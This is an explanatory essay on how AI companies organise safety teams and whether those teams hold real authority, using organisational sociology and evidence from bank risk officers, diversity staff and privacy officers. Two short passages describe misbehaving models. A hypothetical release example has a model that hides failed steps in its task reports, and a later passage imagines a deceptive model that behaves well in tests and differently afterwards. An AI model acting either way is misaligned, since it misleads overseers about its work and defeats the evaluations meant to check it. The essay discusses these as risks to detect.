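# AI safety teams and roles inside AI companies: how they are set up and whether they have real authority

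## Safety teams in AI companies and how sociologists judge them

AI safety teams are groups of employees at companies that build artificial intelligence who study, test for or reduce harm from their company's own systems. Some work in alignment or "preparedness" groups, others work in responsible AI, ethics, or trust and safety, and a few hold a position that requires them to sign off before a release. The term "safety staff" covers all of them.

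Over roughly the past decade, the large AI companies have founded, merged, renamed and closed safety teams, and observers disagree about what the teams achieved. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) describes both views. One is that a company's own staff are a first line of defence where regulation and outside auditing are limited. Critics instead accuse the companies of "ethics-washing", meaning that they make commitments without changing their technology or business decisions.

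Since the 1970s, long before AI companies had safety teams, sociologists have asked why organisations create departments for safety, personnel or equal opportunity, and when those departments change anything. Institutionalisation is their term for the process by which a practice or role becomes a standing, expected part of an organisation. A role can be institutionalised and still be ceremonial, meaning that it shows commitment to outsiders without changing decisions. A role is substantive if its holders have the information, resources and authority to change decisions, and do change them.

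In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find no consensus on which research counts as AI safety. They defend the broadest definition, under which a project is safety research if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This includes work on bias and privacy as well as on terrorism and systems that act on their own against human interests. They argue that many researchers would probably accept this definition, yet often speak and act as if only catastrophic risks from future systems counted. The definition also matters inside a company, because it determines whether managers treat someone's objection to a product as a safety objection.

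### The work itself

Alignment researchers try to make a model do what its developers and users intend. A common technique is to have people compare pairs of outputs and to train the model towards the ones they prefer. This works because judging an answer is usually easier than writing one, but it fails when the answers become too difficult for people to judge. One proposed solution is debate, in which a second system (often a copy of the first) attacks an answer while the first defends it, and a person decides who won. Other alignment researchers work on interpretability, the study of the computations that turn a model's input into its output.

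A second group tests models for dangerous capabilities, such as giving usable instructions for making a dangerous chemical. In red-teaming, testers first write down a threat model, which describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and then play the part of an ill-intentioned user. Many companies now tie these tests to a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. The policy often names a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company must apply stronger protections.

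Protection against misuse is closer to ordinary engineering. Staff remove hazardous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, filter what users type and what the model returns, and close the accounts of people who abuse it. Governance and reporting staff write the framework, track whether colleagues follow it, present the evidence to executives and the board, and draft the system card, the developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and protections.

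### One release, and who can refuse

To see how these kinds of work meet, suppose a frontier developer (a company that builds models at or near the most capable level) plans to release a new model in six weeks.

Alignment researchers examining early versions of the model notice that it sometimes hides failed steps when it reports on a long programming task. They want another round of training, which takes computing time. The head of research allocates that time and so has the power to refuse at this point.

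In the second week, the testers find that the model answers questions about growing a pathogen about as well as specialists do. The company's threshold is "significant help to a novice", but the test measured only written answers, and nobody has watched a novice work in a laboratory. The testers can say only that they cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. Somebody must decide what the result means. That may be a greater power than any veto, because the framework's duties begin only once someone has declared the threshold crossed.

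Suppose the misuse team builds a filter for biology questions, and product managers complain that it turns away students. The two sides bargain over how sensitive to make it. Governance staff then summarize the test results, the protections and the remaining doubts in a recommendation, and a committee of executives or the chief executive alone decides. The board may have a right to reverse the decision, but this helps only if its members hear of the dispute before launch.

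The testers can say that they have not shown the model to be safe, the misuse team can say that its filter is not ready, and the governance staff can say that the company has not met its own framework. Each can block the launch only if it requires their agreement. Otherwise, executives can treat the objection as advice and weigh it against revenue and a rival's launch date. Whoever sets the schedule can also overrule the testers in advance, for example by allowing six weeks for the pathogen question when a proper test takes ten.

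A refusal by safety staff can change a release without stopping it. They may win a month's delay, a release to fewer customers or a stricter filter. Anyone who looks only for cancelled products will miss most of this influence, but will exaggerate it by counting every meeting the staff attended.

### Formal structure as ceremony

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) gives the classic explanation of why a company would create an office and then not let it decide anything. It argues that organisations set up departments, job titles and procedures partly to coordinate work, which was the usual explanation, and partly because society comes to share beliefs about what a proper organisation contains. An organisation that adopts the expected parts gains legitimacy, which brings money, recruits and protection from criticism. Meyer and Rowan call these beliefs myths, meaning that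 people take them for granted without checking whether the arrangement produces results, not that the beliefs are false.

Safety departments are among their examples. Once safety has become a public issue with its own laws and professions, an organisation needs safety rules, a safety department and a safety programme to avoid being accused of negligence. A No Smoking sign helps with this even if nobody enforces it. They also observe that accountants value units such as safety departments based on what similar units cost outside the organisation, whether or not the unit measurably contributes to output.

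The expected parts often get in the way of the work. An organisation that refused to adopt them would lose support. One that admitted they do not fit would destroy the legitimacy they bring, and one that promised reform would concede that its present structure is inadequate. Meyer and Rowan think that organisations mostly turn to decoupling instead, which means keeping the structure but loosening its connection to the daily work. Managers delegate awkward matters to professionals and do not look closely. Goals become vague, or categories replace results: "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients. Schools produce students, not learning." Data on performance disappear from view. People settle conflicts through personal relations, because applying the formal rules would expose the contradictions.

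A presumption that everyone is acting competently and in good faith holds such an organisation together. Inspection threatens that presumption, so Meyer and Rowan expect these organisations to keep inspection to a minimum or turn it into a ritual. Outsiders such as boards, accrediting bodies and government agencies also tend to accept credentials and categories at face value, because checking them takes resources and is unsettling.

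Organisations can end up this way without cynical leaders. Meyer and Rowan insist that the confidence such arrangements create is not fraudulent, and that people committed to a ceremonial structure often work hard behind the scenes to make things come out right. They also leave open whether decoupled organisations serve society worse overall. Their article makes an argument illustrated with examples, many of them from schools and hospitals, and ends with hypotheses for others to test. It gives a reason to suspect that a safety office is ceremonial, but does not show that any particular one is.

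Meyer and Rowan place organisations on a continuum from producers whose output customers can easily inspect to bodies like schools, whose output is hard to appraise. The producers must keep their structure and work closely aligned, while the schools survive on people's confidence in them. An AI company seems to sit at both ends. Customers can find out within days whether a new model writes better code, but they cannot observe the attack that a filter prevented or the deception that another month of training would have removed. We would then expect the company to control its capabilities work tightly and its safety work more loosely. This is an inference from the theory, but it explains how one firm can be exacting about a benchmark score and vague about a safety threshold.

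### Two gaps

In their review *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) later distinguished two kinds of decoupling: a gap between policy and practice, and a gap between means and ends. They considered the second more prevalent and more consequential, but argued that scholars had neglected it and focused on the first.

Policy–practice decoupling is a gap between what an organisation's rules say and what it does. Ahlawat and her co-authors found an AI example when they interviewed 26 people in the United States who were working on AI ethics at technology companies or had done so within the previous three years. These employees had often managed to establish review steps, documentation and reusable tools, but these often did not change product decisions, because the staff had no authority over products and depended on the backing of leaders. Ahlawat and her colleagues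 also report that staff relied on building informal relationships, as Meyer and Rowan would expect where formal rules do not bind. The evidence is limited because it comes from the people whose advice went unheeded, and a product manager might have described the same dispute as a bad idea rightly turned down.

In means–ends decoupling, people follow the rules, but the rules fail to achieve the organisation's purpose in adopting them. For example, a developer might run every test in its safety framework on time, with competent staff, and publish the results. An auditor would find no breach. But the tests consist of observing what the model does in chosen situations, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini report that many researchers doubt such behavioural evidence can supply the guarantees that more autonomous systems will need. A model capable of deception might behave well in the tests and differently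 afterwards, so the developer could comply fully and still release a dangerous system.

Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, a theoretical article on voluntary sustainability standards, argues that this second gap occurs mainly where outsiders struggle to understand practices, trace causes and measure performance. Frontier AI fits that description about as well as any industry could. Research on corporate responsibility has also turned to this gap. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) urges researchers to study how companies' programmes affect society and the environment, as well as whether companies carry them out.

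According to Bromley and Powell, a gap between means and ends makes internal structures more complex, keeps organisations in perpetual reform, and diverts resources from core goals. In an AI company, this might mean new committees, a framework that staff rewrite every year, and researchers who spend their weeks on documentation. But these signs can also have innocent explanations. For example, a company whose scientists are learning quickly ought to rewrite its framework often. To tell improvement from drift, one has to look at what a revision changed, and in particular whether staff tightened a test because it had missed something or loosened it because a model was about to fail.

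Identifying the two gaps also takes different evidence. Records and witnesses can show whether a company broke its own policy. Showing that a policy doesn't work even when the company follows it faithfully requires independent knowledge of the harm, and for rare catastrophes that knowledge may not exist until it is too late.

### Why the companies come to look alike

If offices spread because people expect companies to have them, companies in the same industry should become more alike. Sociologists call this tendency isomorphism. In *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted in 2000), DiMaggio and Powell start from the paradox that managers acting rationally to change their organisations make them more and more similar. They describe three processes that produce this similarity.

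Coercive isomorphism comes from outside pressure, for example when a legislature requires a published framework or a large customer will not sign a contract without one. In mimetic isomorphism, executives who are unsure what a good safety office looks like copy one from a company that appears to know. Normative isomorphism comes from shared training and careers, as when the same few hundred specialists move between laboratories, attend the same conferences and bring the same ideas of a proper safety team with them.

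In a Bergen lecture forty years after the original article, also titled *The Iron Cage Revisited*, Powell (2023) summarised the argument, beginning with a condition that people often forget. Where competition is fierce and selects strongly on performance, it makes organisations similar by itself. The three other pressures operate in well-structured fields where such competition is absent. They can still shape safety offices in AI, even though it is one of the most competitive industries, because buyers choose models on capability and price, and hardly anyone can choose on the quality of a safety office.

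Charley Johnson, who writes a newsletter on technology and society, argues that responsible AI suffers from too much legitimacy. In his view, organisations publish principles, convene advisory boards and appoint responsible-AI leads, but treat whether any of this changes decisions as secondary. Johnson calls this impression anecdotal in *The Responsible AI Cage*, and it should be weighed as such. Even if companies copy each other's safety structures, that does not prove the structures are empty, since a company can copy a good arrangement for poor reasons and still benefit from it. Meyer and Rowan expected organisations in an industry to share formal structures while differing widely in practice. If they were right, readers can infer very little about which developers listen to their safety teams from knowing which ones have them.

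The theory has known weaknesses, several of which Powell raised himself. It explains how practices gain standing but not how they lose it, a serious gap in a field where companies close teams as readily as they open them. It is also unclear about what happens when the pressures conflict, for instance when two groups of professionals want different things. Beckert (2010) argues that the mechanisms DiMaggio and Powell identified can also make organisations less alike. This could happen in AI if a developer set up a stricter safety office than its rivals to recruit researchers who distrust those rivals.

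### Jurisdiction

Isomorphism may explain why an office exists, but whether the people in it get to decide anything is a question about occupations. The standard work on that question is Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988). Its central concept is jurisdiction, a profession's recognised right to decide a certain kind of question. Doctors have jurisdiction over illness, and engineers over whether a bridge will stand.

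In Abbott's account, professional work has three parts. The practitioner classifies the problem (diagnosis), reasons from the classification to a course of action when the link is not obvious (inference), and acts (treatment). All three draw on a body of abstract knowledge. This knowledge lets a profession survive because its members can use it to redefine old problems, claim new ones and defend their work against rivals. An occupation that has only technique has little protection when someone else learns or automates it. Jurisdictions, the areas of work that professions control, also form a system, so one group generally gains work at another's expense. Groups compete for jurisdiction in law, in public opinion and in the workplace, and a group can win in one of these and lose in another.

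Abbott allowed for settlements in which a profession lacks full control and is subordinate to another, shares a territory with it, or has only an advisory right to interpret or qualify what the other does. Most AI safety staff appear to be in the advisory position. Their diagnosis is the capability test, their inference is the judgement of how much risk the result implies, and their treatment is a filter, more training or a delay. In the invented release above, safety staff controlled the diagnosis, argued about the inference and had to ask for the treatment.

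Safety researchers also lack the licence and specialist knowledge that set doctors apart. A safety researcher usually has the same machine-learning training as the colleague who built the model, and that colleague can read the test results too. When they disagree about whether a score is alarming, the safety researcher cannot easily appeal to knowledge that the colleague lacks. Lawyers, security engineers and product managers also claim a say in the decision.

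### Vague laws and the firms that fill them in

Legislation meant to give safety staff the legal backing they lack at work can go wrong, and the sociologist Lauren Edelman spent much of her career showing why, using American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbade employers to discriminate but left much unclear about what compliance required. Employers still had to show that they were complying, so they created visible structures such as equal-opportunity offices, written policies and internal complaint procedures.

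Personnel specialists and lawyers promoted these structures as legally required, partly because the structures raised their own standing. The structures spread until they looked like normal good practice. Judges then began to treat their presence as evidence that an employer had complied with the law, sometimes without asking whether they worked. The firms subject to the law had therefore helped define what it meant. Edelman called this legal endogeneity because the content of the law comes from within the field it regulates.

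She worried that once working and decorative procedures count equally as compliance, courts can no longer tell them apart. She did not think every such structure was a sham, and a complaint procedure, for example, can protect people. Ahlawat and colleagues cite the legal scholar Ari Waldman's parallel claim that in privacy law, extensive documentation takes the place of protecting consumers.

The theory implies a particular danger for AI. If a statute requires developers to manage "catastrophic risk" responsibly but leaves the details open, developers will be the first to fill them in, through their own frameworks, and a regulator that needs a benchmark may adopt those frameworks. Safety staff would then gain legal recognition, but for the version of their job that their employers had found tolerable.

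### What unsettled standards do

The lack of settled technical standards in AI safety matters in all these theories. There is no agreed test for whether a model is safe to release, and researchers do not agree on what the field includes.

The first effect of the difficulty in measuring a safety team's success is to encourage imitation. DiMaggio and Powell tie imitation to uncertainty, and Powell writes in a shorter version that organisations imitate when success is ambiguous or unpredictable. An executive who could measure how much risk a safety team removes would have less reason to consider what a competitor calls its team.

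The lack of agreed standards also weakens safety researchers' claim to decide whether a model should be approved. Abbott argues that a profession must be able to move from diagnosis to treatment by reasoning that others accept as its own. A structural engineer who refuses to approve a bridge can cite a load calculation and a design code, and an executive who overrules that refusal is rejecting established engineering. A safety researcher who refuses to approve a model may have a troubling score, a plausible account of how the model could be misused, and colleagues who disagree about how to interpret both. An executive who overrules the researcher can say, often sincerely, that the evidence was inconclusive and that someone had to make a business judgement.

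Loose standards can also help low-ranking staff, because they leave room for discretion. Ahlawat and colleagues draw on a long line of research on how front-line staff end up making much of the policy because they interpret general rules in particular cases. A tester who decides what "significant help to a novice" means is making policy in this way. Fixed standards would give that tester a stronger position in a dispute but less freedom to respond to a danger that the people who wrote the standards did not foresee. Which effect is stronger probably depends on who reviews the interpretation, since discretion helps the tester little if a vice-president can substitute a different reading just before a launch.

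### When ceremony becomes real

Offices that start out as symbolic can come to affect what an organisation does. Two detailed ethnographic studies from 2010 show organisations closing a gap between policy and practice that they had tolerated for years, a process sociologists call recoupling.

Tim Hallett studied an urban elementary school in the United States where accountability policies existed on paper but teachers ran their classrooms much as they liked. A new principal took the policies seriously and began to enforce them. This caused turmoil, as teachers lost their sense of how their work fitted together and fought the principal openly. Hallett's case shows that one office-holder who believes in a mandate can make it binding in practice, and that people used to a gap between policy and practice will experience the change as an attack.

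András Tilcsik studied a government agency in a post-communist country that had formally adopted a new budgeting method, while senior officials went on dividing the money as before. To keep up the appearance of reform, the agency hired people trained in the new method. These recruits believed in it, and as their numbers and influence grew, they began to use it for actual decisions.

Similarly, an AI company that creates a safety team for its reputation must staff it with credible people, who in this field tend to care about the outcome. They build tests, make allies, learn when decisions are made and start to object. Meyer and Rowan allowed for this when they described participants who make things work backstage.

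Yet conviction was not enough in either case. Hallett's principal also had formal authority over the teachers, and Tilcsik's recruits needed time and growing numbers. A safety team may have none of these if it sits outside the line of command and the company can dissolve it at short notice. Recoupling can also be reversed. If the staff who take the mandate seriously resign after losing an argument, those who remain are likely to be more accommodating, and the office may become ceremonial again while its title and published duties stay the same. Both studies cover single organisations, so they don't show how often recoupling happens.

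### Five questions to ask of a safety role

Five questions drawn from these theories separate a substantive role from a ceremonial one. They are about conduct, because a ceremonial role would also have a title and a charter.

1. Do the people in the role see what they need? They need access to the model in the form that customers will receive, early enough to test it, along with raw results, reports of incidents and the launch schedule. An office that learns of a release from the announcement cannot alter it, however strong its formal powers.

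2. Do they receive the resources the company promised? In AI this means computing power, specialist staff and time. A promise costs little on the day a company makes it, and the later allocation shows how managers rank the work when a product team wants the same machines.

3. Do they hold a decision that others must obtain? This is Abbott's jurisdiction in its workplace form. The test is whether a launch can lawfully proceed, under the company's own rules, without their agreement, and who may override them. A right to be consulted is weaker than a right to approve, and a right to approve is weak if the same executive who wants the launch can waive it unseen.

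4. Does the role survive a dispute with management? Many arrangements look solid until a safety officer opposes something that matters commercially. Afterwards one can check whether the office kept its powers and its staff, and whether the objector kept the job. Where no serious dispute has occurred, the answer is unknown. Years of harmony may mean that executives respect the office, or that its holders have learned what not to raise.

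5. Does the role change products or releases? A delay, a stricter filter, a narrower launch and a cancelled model all count, provided that the safety staff's intervention made the difference.

The fifth question matters most and is the hardest to answer. An influential safety team may leave little trace in the record, because product managers who expect an objection may fix a problem before anyone raises it. A company may also credit its safety staff with a delay that it needed anyway because it lacked computing power. Documents and testimony from the time of the decision are therefore better evidence than later announcements. The most informative cases are those in which safety staff and executives wanted different things and an outsider can find out who got their way.

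## Earlier cases: bank risk officers, privacy officers and diversity staff

Nobody has compared dozens of AI companies over many years to see whether those with safety teams cause less harm, because there are too few frontier developers and no agreed way to measure harm. Researchers have made such comparisons for two older roles, the chief risk officer in banks and the diversity officer in large workplaces. Chief privacy officers are a third precedent, but the research on them relies mainly on interviews. In all three cases, companies under pressure from law or public opinion gave a specialist the job of changing how more powerful colleagues behaved.

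### Banks that appointed a risk officer

A chief risk officer is the executive who tracks whatever could cause a bank heavy losses, across all its departments. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2013, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) found that 40% of the large American banks they studied had one in 1994, and that all of them did by 2008, in the middle of the financial crisis.

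After a series of scandals around the turn of the century, the federal government introduced new rules on risk, and many banks responded by promoting a risk specialist to chief risk officer. In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) tracked the use of derivatives at the 157 largest American banks from 1995 to 2010. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a currency or a borrower's ability to repay. Banks with a chief risk officer were more likely to use the riskiest kinds, such as credit derivatives and privately negotiated options and swaps, but no more likely to use futures and forwards, which are older and safer. In its account of the research, the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked at the time, calls the difference substantial but gives no average figure.

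If growing banks had simply hired a risk officer and traded more of everything, they should also have traded more futures and forwards, which are safer.

Pernell and colleagues propose two mechanisms, the first of which concerns what risk specialists wanted. These specialists had risen in the 1980s by helping banks through crises, and lost influence in the boom of the 1990s, when few people feared a catastrophe. So they began to present themselves as people who could raise profits, and in Abbott's terms won jurisdiction by changing the problem they claimed to solve. Their stated aim became to maximise "risk-adjusted returns", meaning profit relative to the risk taken. By the time banks promoted them, they already saw the new derivatives as the right tools for this.

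The other mechanism is moral licensing: people who have done something virtuous tend to feel freer to lapse afterwards. In this case, the virtuous act was the bank's appointment of a risk officer. Trading desk managers could then assume that someone else was watching the risks, and they policed themselves less.

The main weakness is that banks chose when to make the appointment. A bank that already planned to expand in credit derivatives had a good reason to hire someone who understood them, so the plan may have caused the appointment. Data on holdings also can't separate the two mechanisms, since both predict the same increase. Separating them would require knowing who proposed the trades and who approved them. In the University of Toronto account, Pernell also notes that many Canadian banks appointed risk officers before the crisis but did not get into nearly as much trouble. She asks whether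 those officers had a different agenda, or whether chief executives and investors restrained them.

### Banks where the risk officer had standing

Ellul and Yerramilli reached a more favourable result for almost the same years. Their sample covered 1995 to 2010 and included 72 listed bank groups, which held 78% of the assets of the American banking system. They went through annual reports and regulatory filings by hand to build an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk function was.

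Four of the six items in the index measure whether the bank had a risk officer, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two measure whether any independent member of the board's risk committee had worked in finance and whether the committee met more often than average. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, combined the six into the single score that best captures how they vary together.

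Their main outcome was tail risk, defined as the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. It averaged 4.7% across the sample. They related each bank's tail risk to its index score the year before, controlling for size, profitability, bad loans and many other factors. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with tail risk 5.4% lower in the simplest comparison, and 13.2% lower when they compared each bank with itself over time. Those reductions correspond to an average fall of about 4.4% and 4.1%, instead of 4.7%.

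Banks with stronger risk functions in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns during the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. A score one standard deviation higher on the index was associated with about 10.6% lower tail risk. Ellul and Yerramilli warn against expecting differences this large in ordinary years.

Cautious bankers may both take fewer risks and appoint stronger risk officers, in which case the officers may have contributed nothing. Some of the paper's own evidence supports this explanation. Banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions in the following years and did not strengthen them more than other banks did, which suggests a persistent culture rather than learning from the crisis.

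To get around the problem, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000. They assumed that these changes at other banks could affect the bank's later risk only through its own risk function. The link to lower tail risk remained. They conclude that changes in a bank's appetite for risk cannot explain the whole result, but say that both explanations are probably at work and very hard to separate.

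### Whether the two findings conflict

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they compare banks in different ways and measure different outcomes. Pernell and colleagues compared the holdings of banks that had a chief risk officer with those of banks that did not. Ellul and Yerramilli graded the strength of each bank's risk function and looked at how far its share price fell. A bank could hold more credit derivatives than its rivals, and its share price could still fall less on a bad day.

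Ellul and Yerramilli's 2010 draft reported that banks with strong risk functions traded fewer derivatives during the crisis. The 2012 version, which accounted for the outsized trading of the very largest banks, found no significant link. The study is therefore not good evidence that strong risk officers kept banks out of derivatives.

A risk officer may have little effect without high standing in the bank, and many lacked it. Counting each bank in each year as one observation, Ellul and Yerramilli found a risk officer in 81% of cases, one with executive rank in 40%, and one among the five best-paid executives in only 21%.

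But their evidence that the officer's standing matters is weaker than it first appears. The index combines whether a bank has a risk officer with how senior that officer is. When they separated the officer's relative pay from the quality of the board committee, higher pay was associated with higher profits during the crisis, while lower tail risk and a smaller share of bad loans were associated mainly with a better committee. When they compared each bank with itself over the whole period, neither pay nor committee quality on its own had a significant link to tail risk. Paying the risk officer well may make little difference unless some directors understand what the officer tells them.

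Authority helps officers achieve their aims, whatever those aims are. Pernell says that banks made their risk officers executives and gave them much more power, which the officers then used to encourage the derivatives.

The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 in response to the financial crisis, required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee of the board, and those with at least $50 billion to name a chief risk officer. Because Congress set the thresholds, researchers could treat the law as a natural experiment. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that neither requirement had a causal effect on how much risk banks took. This fits the view that an office does little by itself. But many large banks already had a risk officer by then, so the law may have changed little there,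 and large banks faced several other new rules in the same years.

Some directors have tried to protect the risk officer's authority through written rules. James Lam, who chaired the risk committee at E*Trade Bank, told Banking Dive, a trade publication, that he had put in writing that the chief executive could not hire or fire the risk officer, or change their pay, without the committee's approval. Lam also said that Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, had lacked a strong, independent risk officer. The bank had gone most of the previous year without a permanent one. An outsider could check a company's documents for a clause like Lam's, though none of this proves that it would have saved the bank.

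### Diversity staff and committees

American employers created equal-opportunity offices partly to show that they were complying with a vague law, as Edelman described. They also left unusually good records, because private employers with more than 100 staff must tell the federal government every year how many people of each sex and ethnic group they employ in each of nine broad job categories, including management.

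Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, obtained these reports for 708 workplaces from 1971 to 2002. They then surveyed the personnel managers to find out which diversity programmes each workplace had adopted, and when. They used statistical models to compare each workplace before and after adoption, allowing for national trends and changes in things like size, lawsuits and the local labour force.

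Three of the seven programmes gave somebody responsibility for results: a written affirmative-action plan with yearly goals, a committee drawn from several departments, and full-time diversity staff. Two others, training and evaluations that graded managers on diversity, were meant to reduce managers' bias, and the last two, networking and mentoring, to reduce the isolation of women and minority employees. The table gives the change in the odds that a manager belonged to each group after a workplace adopted the programme. Odds are the share of managers in the group divided by the share outside it. A dash means no statistically significant change.

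| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative-action plan | +9% | – | +4% |
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity training | – | −7% | – |
| Diversity evaluations | +6% | – | −8% |
| Networking | +8% | – | −9% |
| Mentoring | – | +24% | – |

Only committees and full-time staff were associated with gains for all three groups. Yet by 2002, just 19% of the workplaces had a committee and 11% had full-time staff, while 39% had training, which can be expensive.

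The gains were smaller than the percentages suggest. In the average workplace that set up a committee, black women went from 1.4% of managers to 1.8%. Where an employer appointed full-time staff, black men went from 2.1% to 2.4%. Kalev and colleagues say that such programmes will not soon change the makeup of management.

Assigning responsibility for diversity also seemed to make other programmes work better. Training did more for white women, and mentoring more for black women, in workplaces that also had a plan, a committee or dedicated staff. Kalev and colleagues draw on the theory of decoupling to argue that managers with production targets to meet neglect diversity when it is everyone's general responsibility but no specific person's job.

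Outside enforcement also had effects. After a discrimination lawsuit, the odds rose by about 15% for white women and by 3% to 5% for black women and black men. Signing a government contract, which brings formal affirmative-action duties, produced no direct gain for any group. But when federal officials reviewed whether a contractor was complying, the odds rose by about 8% for both white women and black men.

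As with the banks, employers chose their programmes, so a new management that wanted change might have both set up a committee and promoted more women. Kalev and colleagues checked for this by testing for unusual changes two and three years before adoption and by leaving out employers that never adopted a given programme, and the results held. Personnel managers also had to recall the dates of decisions made long ago, although restricting the analysis to the years after 1990 made little difference. The federal form puts every job above first-line supervisor into one category, so it does not show whether women and black employees reached the senior posts.

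Kalev and colleagues recorded whether a company had a diversity committee or post, but not what it could decide. Having one was associated with better results, which complicates the lesson from the banks. One possible reason is that even an officer with no power over promotions could show an executive that a department had promoted no women in five years, and the government received the same figures. The committees may have worked differently, since their members came from various departments and levels of management, and some could change how their own departments hired.

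### Privacy officers: influence or paperwork

Privacy officers had no such number. Their main evidence of harm was a leak, and a company with no known leaks might have been careful or just lucky. In this respect, they resemble AI safety staff more than bank risk officers or diversity staff do.

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, two Berkeley scholars, gave the optimistic account in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011). They interviewed nine American chief privacy officers whom other specialists regarded as leaders in the field. Although the United States had no general privacy statute and critics thought its law weak and patchy, the officers described gaining influence, partly because the rules were vague. The Federal Trade Commission could punish "unfair or deceptive" practices without having defined them in advance, and state laws required companies to tell customers when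 their data had leaked. Because executives could not look up what was safe, they needed someone who could judge what regulators and customers would object to next, and that gave the privacy officer a place in discussions of strategy and product design.

Bamberger and Mulligan later extended the interviews to four European countries in their book *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). They found the most influential officers in the United States and Germany, which have very different privacy laws. In France and Spain, officers focused more on meeting a regulator's formal requirements and had less say in what their companies built.

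For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), the legal scholar Ari Waldman interviewed less senior people, including engineers and designers as well as lawyers and privacy specialists. The ambitious idea of privacy that chief privacy officers had described to Bamberger and Mulligan had rarely reached the people who wrote the software. Many of them took privacy to mean encryption, or a notice for users to accept, and privacy staff had little part in their design work.

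Waldman's book *Industry Unbound* (2021) draws on scores of interviews and internal documents to describe how technology companies limited what their privacy staff could do. Managers gave them small budgets and placed them under lawyers whose task was to reduce liability. The staff completed assessments and kept records, which let the company show that it had a process, but product design continued much as before. He thinks many of these employees sincerely believed they were protecting users.

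The disagreement comes partly from whom the researchers asked. A chief privacy officer can accurately describe which meetings she attends and whether the chief executive listens, and an engineer at the same company can accurately say that no one ever made him change a design. The nine officers were chosen for their reputation, so they cannot represent the profession, and Waldman's interviews cannot show how common the constraints he describes are. Neither project measured whether users' data was any safer, so neither has an effect size.

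### What carries over to AI

The measures of standing would be easy to apply to AI developers. A researcher could record whether a developer's head of safety is an executive, how their pay compares with the head of research's, who can dismiss them, and whether any director on the relevant committee can interpret the results of a capability test. But Ellul and Yerramilli could build their index because listed companies must publish much of this information, which unlisted developers do not have to do. Even with full disclosure, there are too few frontier developers for the kind of statistical analysis that was possible with 72 banks over sixteen years, so research on AI companies will have to rely on close study of particular disputes.

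The outcome measures from these earlier cases transfer badly to AI safety. A bank's share price reflects danger to the bank, at least after the fact, but the worst harms from an AI model may fall on people who own no shares in the company that built it. A developer could give its safety team another measure, such as the share of dangerous requests that the model refuses. Safety staff could then use that number as evidence in arguments, as diversity staff did with the federal headcounts, but it could also mislead them. In Pernell and colleagues' account, risk officers had a precise measure, the risk-adjusted return, and pursuing it led them towards the derivatives.

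The history of bank risk officers is probably the most useful warning for AI safety staff, and it doesn't depend on any measure of harm. In a boom, people hired to prevent disasters have to justify their jobs to executives. An AI safety team might say that its tests help to win cautious business customers or speed up a launch. This may well be true and may protect the team's budget, but after several years of justifying itself this way, the team may start choosing work that helps sales or launches. Banks eventually learned from the 2008 crisis what their risk officers had missed, but an AI company might have no comparable sign until a serious accident.

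Investors are unlikely to correct the problem in the meantime. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with strong risk functions had higher share returns in the crisis years, but they found no association in ordinary years. An executive who weakened the function in good times could therefore expect no loss in share returns.

Moral licensing could occur in AI companies too, if engineers who build a model test it less carefully because a safety team exists. Nobody appears to have tested this. A company could start by checking whether its other engineers report fewer problems after it creates a safety team.

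Vague rules helped the privacy officers whom Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed because a regulator might punish a wrong guess. Without such a regulator, vagueness mostly helps the executive who wants to go ahead, since nobody can show that the launch breaks a rule. The laws on data leaks may be easier to copy. They required companies to tell customers about a particular kind of event, so nobody had to agree on how to measure privacy. A privacy officer could then ask colleagues whether they wanted their company to be the next one to notify its customers.

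## AI ethics staff in technology companies: what interviews found

Since about 2019, researchers have asked AI ethics staff much the same questions that Waldman asked privacy staff about what they do, who listens to them, and whether their work changes any products. The interviewees mostly worked on biased results, misinformation, toxic output and models whose decisions nobody could explain, rather than on catastrophic risks. But their position was much like that of other safety staff, because colleagues with revenue targets owned the products and set the launch dates.

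### Ethics owners and volunteers

Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd called these employees "ethics owners" in *Owning Ethics* (2019), a study of Silicon Valley companies. Rismani and Moon (2023), in *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, cite Moss and Metcalf's description of ethics owners as people who handle ethical dilemmas with the ordinary tools of technology management and turn public pressure into new company practices. They were responsible for ethical problems in products that other people controlled.

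Metcalf, Moss and boyd traced the difficulty to three beliefs common in the industry: that every problem has a technical solution, that talented engineers will reach the right answer if left alone, and that markets should settle what gets built. An ethics owner whose colleagues hold these beliefs will find it easier to propose a cheap tool than to suggest not building the product. Some employers also defined the job narrowly. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, a review of 161 studies by Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), cites the 2019 work for an instruction to respond to, and ideally avoid, "public calamities". The instruction did not include looking for harmful biases before anyone complained.

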